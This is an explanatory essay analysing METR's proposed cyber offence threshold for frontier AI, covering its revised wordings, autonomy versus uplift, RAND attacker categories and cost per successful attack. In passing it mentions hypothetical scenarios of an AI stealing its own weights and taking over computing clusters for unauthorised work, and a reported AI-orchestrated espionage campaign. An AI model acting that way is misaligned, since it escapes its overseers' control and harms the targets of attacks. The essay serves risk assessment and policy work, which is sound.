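# The cyber offence threshold for frontier AI: autonomous attacks at nation-state level for no more than the cost of human experts

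## What is the threshold, and where does it come from?

The cyber offence threshold is a proposed warning line for companies that build advanced AI. A model reaches it when it can, by itself, carry out cyberattacks of the sophistication and scale usually associated with states, for about the cost of hiring human experts to do the same work, or less. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published this definition in April 2025 in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy that AI companies may copy and adapt. METR has since reworded the definition twice, and the latest wording no longer mentions states.

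### Frontier models, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, though the term has no exact boundary. In April 2025 METR applied its sample policy to any model whose general abilities could, after training, match those of the leading models from the top 5 to 15 AI companies. EU lawmakers chose a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them, but warned that the computation measure might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety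 & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules.

A safety framework is a company's plan for keeping the risks of its frontier AI models at an acceptable level. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a framework covers how the developer identifies ways its systems could lead to catastrophe, how it gathers evidence about what a model can do, which safety measures are adequate for a given level of ability, and how the company will hold itself to the plan. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

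Nine of those twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. METR's template uses the term "risk tier" for the same thing. The developer tests each new model against the threshold and adds the safeguards if the model has reached it or is getting close.

Companies set thresholds before they know what their next model can do largely because of timing. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, often after they have spent the money and while rivals are catching up, which is a bad moment to start deciding how much risk is too much. Some safeguards also take a long time to build. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), the developer cannot get them back, so protection against theft has to exist before the dangerous model does. A published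 threshold also gives outsiders a commitment to hold the company to, though companies can and do change their thresholds. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

### A template for a European rulebook

METR wrote its text to fit European law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Even when companies don't sign, the European Commission draws on the Code to judge what they do instead, as the research organisation GovAI points out in *Managing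 Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this delay as a grace period.

The Code went through three public drafts before the final text. According to the European Commission, the third draft, from March 2025, had 16 commitments on safety and security, all for models with systemic risk. It also called for companies to sort risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers, according to a summary by the legal publisher Lexis+. That explains why METR's first version, dated 7 April 2025, lists the cyber offence threshold under the heading "Unacceptable systemic risk tier". METR used the European draft as a template and wrote sample text for each slot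 in the voice of a hypothetical developer.

METR has been increasingly blunt about how little authority its sample text has. In April it marked the pages "sample" and wrote that the document did not represent its view of an ideal framework. By November 2025 it said that it did not believe the framework was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it did not recommend the framework except as a way of meeting regulatory requirements. The template binds no company, and no developer appears to have adopted its cyber wording. There seems to be no version from 2026, since the changelog ends with version 1.2, of 26 November 2025.

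The threshold has no legal force and, as far as anyone can tell, no company uses it. It is interesting because an organisation whose work is testing frontier models has tried to specify, unusually explicitly, what a dangerous hacking ability would consist of.

### The Code's rules for risk tiers

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Companies that sign the chapter accept three rules about risk tiers:

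- They must define each tier by what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.
- Each tier must be measurable.
- At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has already reached.

A company may use other criteria instead of tiers for some risks, but not for cyber offence, which is one of four risks that every signatory has to address. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Because a company's framework must include a tier that its models haven't reached, the company has to add a higher one once a model passes the highest. Signatories also estimate when they expect to pass their current highest tier, and they leave a safety margin because tests can understate what a model can do. They go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks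 acceptable. Otherwise they hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add protections and assess it again.

The Code also defines cyber offence as the risk that a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems. A model can contribute to that risk by making it much easier for malicious people to start attacking, or by greatly increasing the harm an attack can do. The drafters give the examples of automating the search for software flaws, the writing of exploits, their use in real operations, and the scaling-up of attacks. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Attackers particularly value exploits for zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the people who could fix them, because no fix is available yet.

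This definition doesn't mention states, autonomy or price, so it isn't enough to derive METR's threshold. A model that turned an unskilled criminal into a competent one would fall within the Code's idea of cyber offence, even if the criminal directed every step. Specialists call such help uplift, meaning the added success, speed or scale that a model gives a human attacker. METR wrote about full automation instead, and in a bracketed note it pointed developers to other research they could use to build tiers around uplift. METR also wrote that its tiers are not prescribed by the Code. A company could therefore set a quite different threshold and still meet the three rules.

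### Three wordings

METR revised the template in August 2025 to match the final Code, and again in November, when it extended the template to cover California's new law on frontier AI. Both revisions changed the cyber offence tier.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model can carry out alone | Attacks with the sophistication and scale typical of states | Damaging attacks | Tier 1: damaging attacks. Tier 2: sophisticated campaigns lasting several days, across multiple systems |
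| Cost | Comparable to human experts, or lower | Comparable to human experts, or lower | Tier 1: comparable to human experts, or lower. Tier 2: no condition |
| Test | None built into the definition | 50% reliability on challenges that take a median expert 8 hours | Tier 1: as in August. Tier 2: the same with 40 hours |

An AI meets the cost condition if it costs about as much as human experts, or less. This is stricter on developers than a rule about cheap attacks would be, because a model can meet the condition before it saves an attacker any money. The stricter rule makes some sense because an attacker who wants fifty experts has to find and pay fifty people willing to commit crimes, while fifty copies of a model need only computing power.

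METR explains in its changelog that it made the definition more specific in August because the Code requires measurable tiers. The April wording was hard to measure because "nation-state" describes who usually mounts a certain kind of attack, and no test measures that. In April, METR had named two public sets of test problems, Cybench and eyeballvul, as examples of what a developer might use, but had added that scores on them do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. A company that adopted the April text would have had no way to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

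The August text instead sets a numerical threshold, which a model crosses if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR specifies an "elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out the most it can do through tools, prompts, further training and computing budget.

This made the threshold measurable but considerably less meaningful. Eight hours is one working day for one person. The Code requires every signatory to protect its models against non-state attackers, unless a freely downloadable model is already more capable. It describes such an attacker as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Even without a state behind them, ten people working forty hours a week for three months would put in some 5,000 hours of expert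 work. The comparison is a little unfair, since a long operation consists of many shorter tasks and a model that can do the tasks might also manage the operation. But the August test gives no evidence that it would, because combining the tasks over months, against people who are trying to stop it, takes a different ability from solving any one of them.

METR kept the cost condition in the August definition, but its test measures only how often the model succeeds and how long the challenge would take a person. A model that cost ten times an expert's fee to solve such a challenge could therefore pass the test without meeting the definition. The test also doesn't show whether a model can carry out the "damaging cyberattacks" in the definition, because solving a challenge in a laboratory causes no damage. Testers need separate evidence about cost and damage to determine whether a model meets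 the definition.

In November METR kept the August tier as tier 1 and added tier 2. A model reaches tier 2 when it can run sophisticated attack campaigns over several days with expert-level planning. The matching test uses challenges that take an expert 40 hours, again at 50% reliability. METR writes that such a model could enable "advanced persistent threats", a term security analysts use for prolonged intrusions, mostly by groups working for governments. It adds that the model might automate work that now takes dedicated teams of elite professionals. Tier 2 therefore resembles the threshold of state-level attacks, but it has no cost condition, and each test challenge represents only about one working week for one expert.

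The changelog does not mention the new tier, but the most likely reason METR added it is the Code's third rule. In August, METR had already written in the section on chemical and biological weapons that a company whose models have reached the first tier needs a second. The same reasoning applies to cyber offence. As models approach the eight-hour line, a framework with only that line would soon have no unreached tier left.

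"The METR threshold" can therefore refer to quite different things. A model might pass the eight-hour test and still be far from matching a state's hackers. The April wording sets the most demanding standard for the attacks themselves and is the hardest to test. The later wordings are easier to test, but a pass would be harder to interpret.

### METR's case for the line

In April, METR attached a short justification to the threshold, making three claims. The first is that a model at this level would significantly lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks. The second is that those attacks could seriously damage critical infrastructure, steal data on a large scale, or disrupt systems widely. The third is that, because the model would automate work that now takes teams of skilled people, destructive attacks could become so frequent and large that they would overwhelm existing defences.

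Each claim depends on a further condition. Lower barriers matter much less if attackers are now limited by access to the target, fear of punishment or lack of motive rather than by a shortage of skilled labour. METR illustrated the claim about damage in April with hypothetical scenarios, most of them involving losses in the billions of dollars. For that claim to hold, an attack must succeed against physical systems and the people who run them as well as against software. Whether defences are overwhelmed depends a good deal on how defenders use the same technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, points out that frontier models can also help find and fix flaws faster and detect threats better.

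METR cites no evidence for the three claims, which is perhaps to be expected in a template that it wants developers to rewrite. More surprisingly, it hardly changed them when it changed the definition. In April the claims were about a model that could match the cyber operations of states. In August METR applied them to a model that solves one-day challenges half the time, and softened them only by saying that attacks would increase "significantly" rather than "dramatically". It gave no argument that the weaker model would do the same harm.

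## Why does it ask for autonomous attacks?

METR warns that attacks could overwhelm defences, but this depends on the model replacing skilled people, because attackers would still be short of experts if it only helped them. Every wording of the threshold therefore requires the model to attack "autonomously". METR doesn't define the word, though, and a model can do anything from a little of an attacker's work to nearly all of it.

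### How much the person still does

Suppose a criminal group wants a manufacturer's design files. A model that only advises can explain how a system works or why code fails, but the group plans and carries out the operation. A model with tools can also do parts of the work, such as examining a program for flaws, but a person assigns each task, reads the result and decides what to try next. At the highest degree of autonomy, the group states its goal and the model does the rest, including changing the plan when something fails.

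METR's threshold requires that highest degree of autonomy, but the boundary is blurry because a person can give instructions every minute, every day or only once. METR doesn't specify whether a person may choose the target, approve the riskiest steps or check the results. The scenarios in the April 2025 template don't make this clear either. In one, an AI "enhances" a criminal extortion scheme, which suggests that people are still running it, although the AI selects the victims. In another, an AI steals its own weights, and in a third, it takes over computing clusters to run unauthorised work. Those two may involve no human attacker.

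A person may presumably choose the target, since testers who set hacking challenges also tell the model what to achieve. One of the two routes into OpenAI's highest tier explicitly requires a model that needs only a high-level goal, according to the list of company thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It is less clear whether a person may also supervise the attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people set the objectives and checked the model's findings while the model did most of the work in between, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for hacking ability. That campaign wouldn't count under a strict reading of "autonomously".

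The amount of skilled human time each attack still takes is a more useful measure than whether a person is involved. Someone who picks a target and approves two decisions a day could supervise dozens of operations, which would do much to relieve a shortage of experts. An expert who has to correct the model every ten minutes can supervise only one, which does little to relieve it.

### Skilled labour as the limit

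The basic argument for an autonomy threshold is that autonomy could allow more attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the skill and availability of operators limit how many attacks people can run. Copies of a fully autonomous system could work continuously and attack many targets at once.

Suppose an operation takes 1,000 hours of expert work and a group's experts can supply 10,000 hours a year, enough for ten operations a year. If a model takes over 90% of the work, each operation needs only 100 hours from the experts, and the group can run a hundred a year. At 99%, it can run a thousand. If people still do a fraction f of the skilled work, the same people can run 1/f times as many operations. When f reaches zero, expert labour no longer limits the group, although money, computing power and the supply of worthwhile targets still do.

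This supports METR's concern but also shows a weakness in the threshold. A model that leaves a tenth of the work to people lets the same experts carry out ten times as many attacks, yet it would not meet a strict autonomy threshold. Automating the last tenth matters most to attackers who have no experts, because they cannot supply even a few hours of skilled work.

Testers can also observe autonomy fairly directly, by giving the model a task and seeing whether it finishes. To measure uplift, they have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't, and then decide how large a difference is dangerous. Several companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves developers to judge what the words mean. An uplift threshold also fits poorly with METR's scenario of a model stealing its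 own weights, because there is no human attacker to help.

For chemical and biological weapons, METR chose an uplift threshold, which a model reaches by giving non-experts guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed. METR doesn't explain why it treated hacking differently. The likely reason is that somebody has to handle the materials for a physical weapon, whereas a model with an internet connection could in principle carry out a whole cyberattack.

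### The hardest parts of an attack

The main objection comes from Irregular's *Offense at Scale*. Irregular argues that early safety frameworks focused on whether a model could complete an intrusion alone, and that such tests have an "autonomy-first bias". If testers count only complete successes, a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. Testers could miss steady progress on the few steps that need rare specialists. A model that did those steps reliably would greatly help attackers even if a person directed the operation, and Irregular adds that it would make attacks cheaper.

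A software company with fifty employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion, mainly because the experts have more valuable targets. Many organisations implicitly rely on this assumption, which Irregular calls "attacker scarcity", when they plan their security. If models supplied the expertise that other attackers lack, the small company could become a target well before any model could run an attack alone.

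The essay contains little evidence. Irregular describes one expert-level problem, about forging digital signatures, and writes that such problems marked the boundary between frontier models and real experts until recently, but it gives no success rates. The argument doesn't depend on that example, though.

A model might find a zero-day in widely used software within an hour, where a specialist might need months, but lose track of any longer operation. Five competent criminals who lacked only the ability to find such flaws could then use the model to attack well-protected companies. It would be below METR's threshold because people would still run every attack, but it would meet an uplift threshold.

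This model might pass METR's eight-hour test, since finding a flaw could easily take an expert that long. Irregular's criticism therefore applies more to METR's definition, which is about whole attacks, than to its test.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

To set an uplift threshold, a developer needs to know which parts of an attack are hard. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, investigates this using over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and records of other incidents. The researchers selected seven attack patterns: deceptive messages, malicious software, floods of traffic that knock services offline, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through zero-days. They favoured patterns that were common,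 severe and likely to benefit from AI, so the selection isn't a neutral sample of cybercrime.

The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, meaning the phases that take the most resources from attackers. They divided attacks into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or damage. Ten of Google's specialists in offensive security estimated, phase by phase, the resources needed to repeat thirteen major attacks, the earliest from 2010. They assumed that a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI tools. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

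Preparing the means of attack, which the researchers call weaponization, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took about 36% of the resources on average. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. These figures are rough because only one or two specialists made the estimates for each attack, and a single case can change them a lot. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, a large espionage operation discovered in 2020.

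The averages give a rough check on Irregular's argument. If a model took over all the weaponization and changed nothing else, an attack with these average shares would still need 64% of the original effort, so the same people could run about 1.6 times as many attacks. If the model took over information gathering as well, they could run about 2.2 times as many. Both gains are far smaller than the tenfold increase from a model that takes over 90% of all the work.

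If attackers mainly lack staff time, removing one or two bottlenecks helps them only moderately, and METR is right to care about automating the whole operation. If they mainly lack one rare skill, the averages badly understate the danger, because AI that supplies the skill lets a group mount an attack it couldn't mount before. The survey can't settle which is true, because the specialists estimated the effort for someone who already had the necessary skills. The answer probably depends on the attacker, since a state agency with trained staff is more likely to be short of time and a small criminal group is more likely to be short of skill.

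Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a model on 50 challenges that required skills from the bottleneck phases. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called, which had kept them private so that models could not have learned the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Google model they tested, solved 11:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 2 | 2 |
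| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40%, compared with only about 6% for exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying variations of a generic approach. The researchers allowed only 30 commands per challenge, so the scores may understate what it could have done with more. They concluded that AI at that point mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, but didn't give them breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting flaws and too little on gathering information, evading detection and keeping access to a system, where AI could help attackers considerably.

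The scores went out of date within months. In November 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on a benchmark inspired by this framework, but none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. Irregular worries about roughly this pattern of strong performance on individual problems and failure on longer ones. Yet Google judged that the model had not reached its uplift threshold either, only the lower "alert" level, an early warning that the threshold may be near. High scores on individual problems don't show by themselves how much more harm an attacker could do, so under an uplift threshold somebody still has to judge that.

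### Using both kinds of threshold

METR largely accepts the case for uplift thresholds. In August 2025 it recommended Google DeepMind's framework to developers as research for building uplift tiers. In November it added that a company might need several tiers to cover different scenarios, such as "uplifting novices and uplifting experts", and that its own tiers were not meant to be comprehensive. So METR did consider uplift, but it leaves the difficult work of defining those tiers to others. A company that copied the template unchanged would have no uplift tier for hacking, and its definitions would not cover the model that finds flaws for the five criminals.

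Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used both approaches. A model reached the "cyber autonomy" level if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations, for example through full automation. It reached the "cyber uplift" level if it could cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. METR's April wording is much more demanding than the autonomy level because it combines autonomy with the sophistication of a state.

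Google had dropped the autonomy level by September 2025. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has only an uplift level, which a model reaches when its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the same definition. Having a single level makes some sense, because a model that ran entire attacks for a criminal would also be giving that criminal enormous help. The uplift level doesn't cover a model that attacks without any human wanting it to, but Google deals with that danger in separate rules on models that might undermine human control.

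Most companies in the Frontier Model Forum use some version of both thresholds, one for help to people with little expertise and one for autonomous attacks. The Forum notes that company frameworks generally don't discuss what a model could do for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to cause the most harm. A model could make a state's hackers several times more productive without crossing either threshold, if it gave novices little help and couldn't run an attack alone.

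## What makes an attack as sophisticated as a nation-state's?

To reach the April 2025 threshold, a model had to carry out attacks autonomously and with the "sophistication and scale typically associated with nation-state cyber operations". METR didn't explain why it chose states, but the same document's summary describes attacks at a level "typically requiring well-resourced human experts", and states are the obvious example of attackers with such resources. A state can pay specialists to work on one target for years and can shield them from arrest. Criminals who need an income will usually skip a well-defended target and try an easier one.

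The clause therefore separates long, stealthy operations against well-defended targets from ordinary crime. A model that ran thousands of simple frauds by itself would not reach the April threshold, no matter how much money it stole.

### RAND's five categories

METR could have been more precise, because its template already used a scale of attackers for another purpose, protecting models against theft. That scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale's five categories of "operational capacity", or OC, describe the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the theft of research ideas and kept the definitions unchanged.

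| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Hours of work | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 24 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 120 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 5,000 | Well-known criminal groups |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | 200,000 | Many leading state groups |
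| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 4 million | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The hours are a rough calculation, not part of RAND's definitions. They assume 40-hour weeks and take "several" to mean three and "years" to mean two, so only the orders of magnitude matter. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far fewer resources but already have access.

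"Nation-state" could mean either of two levels in RAND's classification of cyber operations, OC4 or OC5. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. The word "typically" in the threshold suggests OC4, because by RAND's definitions the leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

A model could match only part of what an OC4 attacker has, which includes legal cover, access to communications networks, and staff who recruit informants or work on the ground. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model also includes bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged eight of the 38 feasible only for attackers at OC4 or OC5. At least some criminals could use most of the others, so states probably differ from skilled criminals largely in how reliably and patiently they use similar methods. But the experts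 assumed a target with only basic security, and the gap may well be wider against a well-defended one.

The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Judging a model against published state attacks would therefore probably set the bar too low.

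In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used a similar standard to define "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These are AI systems that independently carry out whole campaigns that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and a million dollars at minimum. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the institute's report, gives the definition. The institute chose this level because it marks the change from opportunistic attacks to sustained campaigns with strategic effects.

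These numbers begin about where OC3 ends, so the minimum is closer to a top criminal group than to a leading intelligence agency. Thirty hackers working for four months put in ten person-years of labour, a tenth of what an OC4 operation takes. A system could therefore meet the institute's definition and still fall well short of METR's April wording.

Both yardsticks measure the resources that go into an attack. But a hundred people can work for a year and achieve very little, and a model has no staff to count, so evaluators have to examine a model's attack itself to decide whether it matches the work of a hundred people.

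### The parts of sophistication

At least five abilities make an attack sophisticated, and documented state operations illustrate each of them:

- Finding new flaws: the WannaCry outbreak of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers in over 150 countries, using an exploit that *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities*, an American study of the market for hacking tools, traces to the US National Security Agency.
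- Stealth: Russian intelligence officers went unnoticed for months inside US government networks during the SolarWinds operation.
- Persistence: Chinese intelligence spent months inside the networks of the US government's personnel office and took the security-clearance files of millions of people, as Just Security recounts.
- Coordination: in December 2015, Russian hackers cut the power at three Ukrainian electricity companies within about half an hour.
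- Adaptation to defenders: within weeks of invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had used up its initial technical resources, and its hackers turned to cruder methods.

The last example is a failure, which suggests that even a leading state struggles to keep up a high standard when defenders respond.

An attacker can have some of these abilities without the others. The attackers behind WannaCry, which the US government blamed on North Korea, did not find the flaw themselves. They used an American exploit that an unidentified group had published a month earlier. They may also have underestimated how hard the worm would be to control. A model could be just as uneven. For instance, it might be excellent at finding flaws but be detected within minutes.

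METR's April wording doesn't specify which of these abilities a model needs, or how many. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compliance framework goes a little further, treating novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as relevant to its risk tiers.

### States as a poor yardstick

States differ enormously in skill. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (around 2019) sorts attackers into established, emerging and opportunistic groups, mainly by organisational maturity, and places states in all three. Emerging attackers succeed only some of the time and cannot attack again immediately. The paper classes North Korea as emerging overall but possibly established in cybercrime, where it had reportedly stolen as much as $2 billion. States can also move up quickly by buying skill, as the United Arab Emirates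 did when it hired former American intelligence staff through a contractor.

METR's use of "nation-state" can be defended if it means "leading state", as most readers would probably assume. Its phrase "typically associated with" is harder to defend, because it relies on the reputation of state hackers. Many state operations use simple means, and that reputation comes partly from people with reasons to exaggerate. Ben Buchanan made this argument in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* and in a shorter article, The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations*, writing that "if everything is sophisticated, nothing is". A victim may get a larger insurance payout if the intruder seems unstoppable, security companies compete for attention, and journalists rarely see the technical evidence.

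Sophistication is also weak evidence that a state carried out an attack. *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (Guitton and Korzak, 2013) argued that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. If states often attack crudely and skilled attacks don't always come from states, calling an attack "nation-state level" adds little to calling it "sophisticated".

However, the use of simple methods is weak evidence of limited ability. An agency that can get in through a careless mistake has no reason to use a rare exploit, which may become useless once defenders discover it. Since the METR threshold is about what a model can do, the model should be compared with what leading states can do when they have to, which is the part of their work the public sees least.

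The April wording also combines sophistication with scale, although attacks often have one without the other. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* lists the severity, scale, duration and precision of well-known attacks separately. Stuxnet was precise and aimed only at Iran's nuclear programme, where it destroyed centrifuges, while WannaCry was global and had no specific target. A model that could carry out only attacks like Stuxnet would fall short of METR's threshold if "scale" means the number of victims, but would reach it if "scale" means the size of the effort. METR's own scenarios leave the meaning unclear, since one involves a worm that spreads across critical systems and another the quiet theft of defence secrets.

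### Whether skill still indicates danger

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over the previous year. The study matched each account's activity to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the AI model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. Claude, Anthropic's model, graded technical skill from the attackers' prompts and use of tools.

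An attacker's skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of methods an attacker used had a similar correlation, 0.27. When the researchers removed skill from the score, the six most dangerous attackers stayed in the same order.

The group behind the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 methods, compared with a median of 16. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, however, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to orchestration. The group had built software that let the model link the stages of an attack and make many of the decisions in between.

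The weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the score reflects how much AI adds to the danger an attacker poses, and experts need less help. Prompts are also only a rough guide to somebody's skill. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so the most careful attackers may be missing. The risk scores are also Anthropic's judgements and don't measure damage directly.

More importantly, the study grades the skill of the person, whereas METR's clause concerns the sophistication of the attack. Jackson and colleagues argue that the two are no longer linked, because AI can give an attacker instant expertise. If so, a skilled model can make an unskilled person dangerous, which is a good reason to test the model, as METR proposes.

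The finding about orchestration is more awkward for METR. The most dangerous attacker in the study stood out for needing little human help to combine fairly ordinary methods. A tester who took "sophistication" to mean rare exploits could have missed that attacker, and would have had a better chance of spotting it by looking for coordination.

### Task length as a replacement

METR's later wordings deal with some of these objections. In August 2025 it referred to "damaging" attacks, which avoided the question of which state it meant and covered crude attacks that do serious harm. It also dropped the condition about scale. But it applied the new definition by estimating how long a challenge would take a human expert, and that measure captures some of the five abilities much better than others.

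Task length best measures the ability to find new flaws, since hard searches usually take experts a long time. It is a poor measure of persistence, because an intruder can stay in a network for a year while doing only a few hours of work. It doesn't measure stealth or adaptation unless the task includes defenders, which METR's definition doesn't require.

When METR added tier 2 in November, it restored part of what it had removed, because campaigns over several days and across multiple systems need coordination and some persistence. Several days is still a modest requirement for a tier that METR links to "advanced persistent threats". According to RAND, most of these last for years before anyone discovers them. The 40-hour challenges fall between OC1 and OC2 in hours of work. An OC4 operation takes about 5,000 times as many hours as one of these challenges, although it too consists of many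 shorter tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, considers human completion times more objective than other measures of a task's difficulty. It acknowledges that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed, and that it has few timings for its six longest tasks. What counts as sophisticated also changes over time, because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, today's advanced capability may become commonplace. The number of expert hours a task takes can change too, since an expert who uses AI will finish sooner, and METR's definition doesn't specify whether the expert may use it.

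So METR has mostly replaced the clause about states rather than clarified it. It could have kept the original idea and specified which attackers it meant by naming OC4. Testers would still have needed a way to recognise an attack at that level, and a high test score would not have been enough. Lukošiūtė (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, a paper that METR cited in April, argues that measuring a model's capabilities is not enough to establish the risk it poses. Safe tests also cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, and these are the kind of target in METR's scenario of stolen defence secrets.

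## Why is the cost compared with that of human experts?

In August 2025, METR removed the reference to states but kept the cost condition. METR doesn't mention price in any of its three claims about the danger, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct.

Once an expert-level model costs as little as human experts, money replaces skill as the main limit on the number of attacks. Suppose a model can carry out an expert-level intrusion for $1 million in computing, and a team of experts would do the same for $100,000. A criminal group with $1 million would hire people, because it could then pay for ten intrusions instead of one, so the model would hardly change the number of attacks. If the model's price fell to $100,000, the group could afford ten intrusions either way, but starting ten copies of the model would be much easier than recruiting ten criminal teams.

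When AI attacks cost less than human experts, more targets also become worth attacking. An intrusion that brings in $50,000 is unprofitable if it costs $100,000. Irregular also expects attackers to try more ways into large organisations as intrusions get cheaper. METR's threshold is reached before these changes, as long as the model is autonomous.

### Expected cost per success

A model that often fails can still be a cheap way to attack, so the price of a single attempt is a poor guide. A better measure is the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt, c, divided by the probability that it succeeds, p:

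expected cost per success = c / p

If one attempt in four succeeds, an attacker needs four attempts on average and pays for all four. The cost per success can fall if each attempt gets cheaper or if a larger share of attempts succeeds.

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools that let it act, competes with a human expert who needs 40 hours at $100 an hour:

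| | One attempt | Probability of success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | $200 | 25% | $800 |
| Human expert | $4,000 | 80% | $5,000 |

The agent is far less reliable than the expert but costs less than a sixth as much per success. Their costs per success would be equal if the agent succeeded only 4% of the time (200 / p = 5,000). Such an agent would meet METR's cost condition but would fail METR's test, which requires 50% reliability.

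The calculation makes the agent look cheaper than it is because it leaves out several costs. If an expert spends two hours checking each run, a run costs $400 instead of $200, each success costs $1,600, and the agent must succeed in at least 8% of runs to cost no more than a human expert. Attackers also need infrastructure. If setting up the agent cost $50,000, the attacker would need about twelve successes to recover that at the original prices, so the agent mainly saves money for people who attack often.

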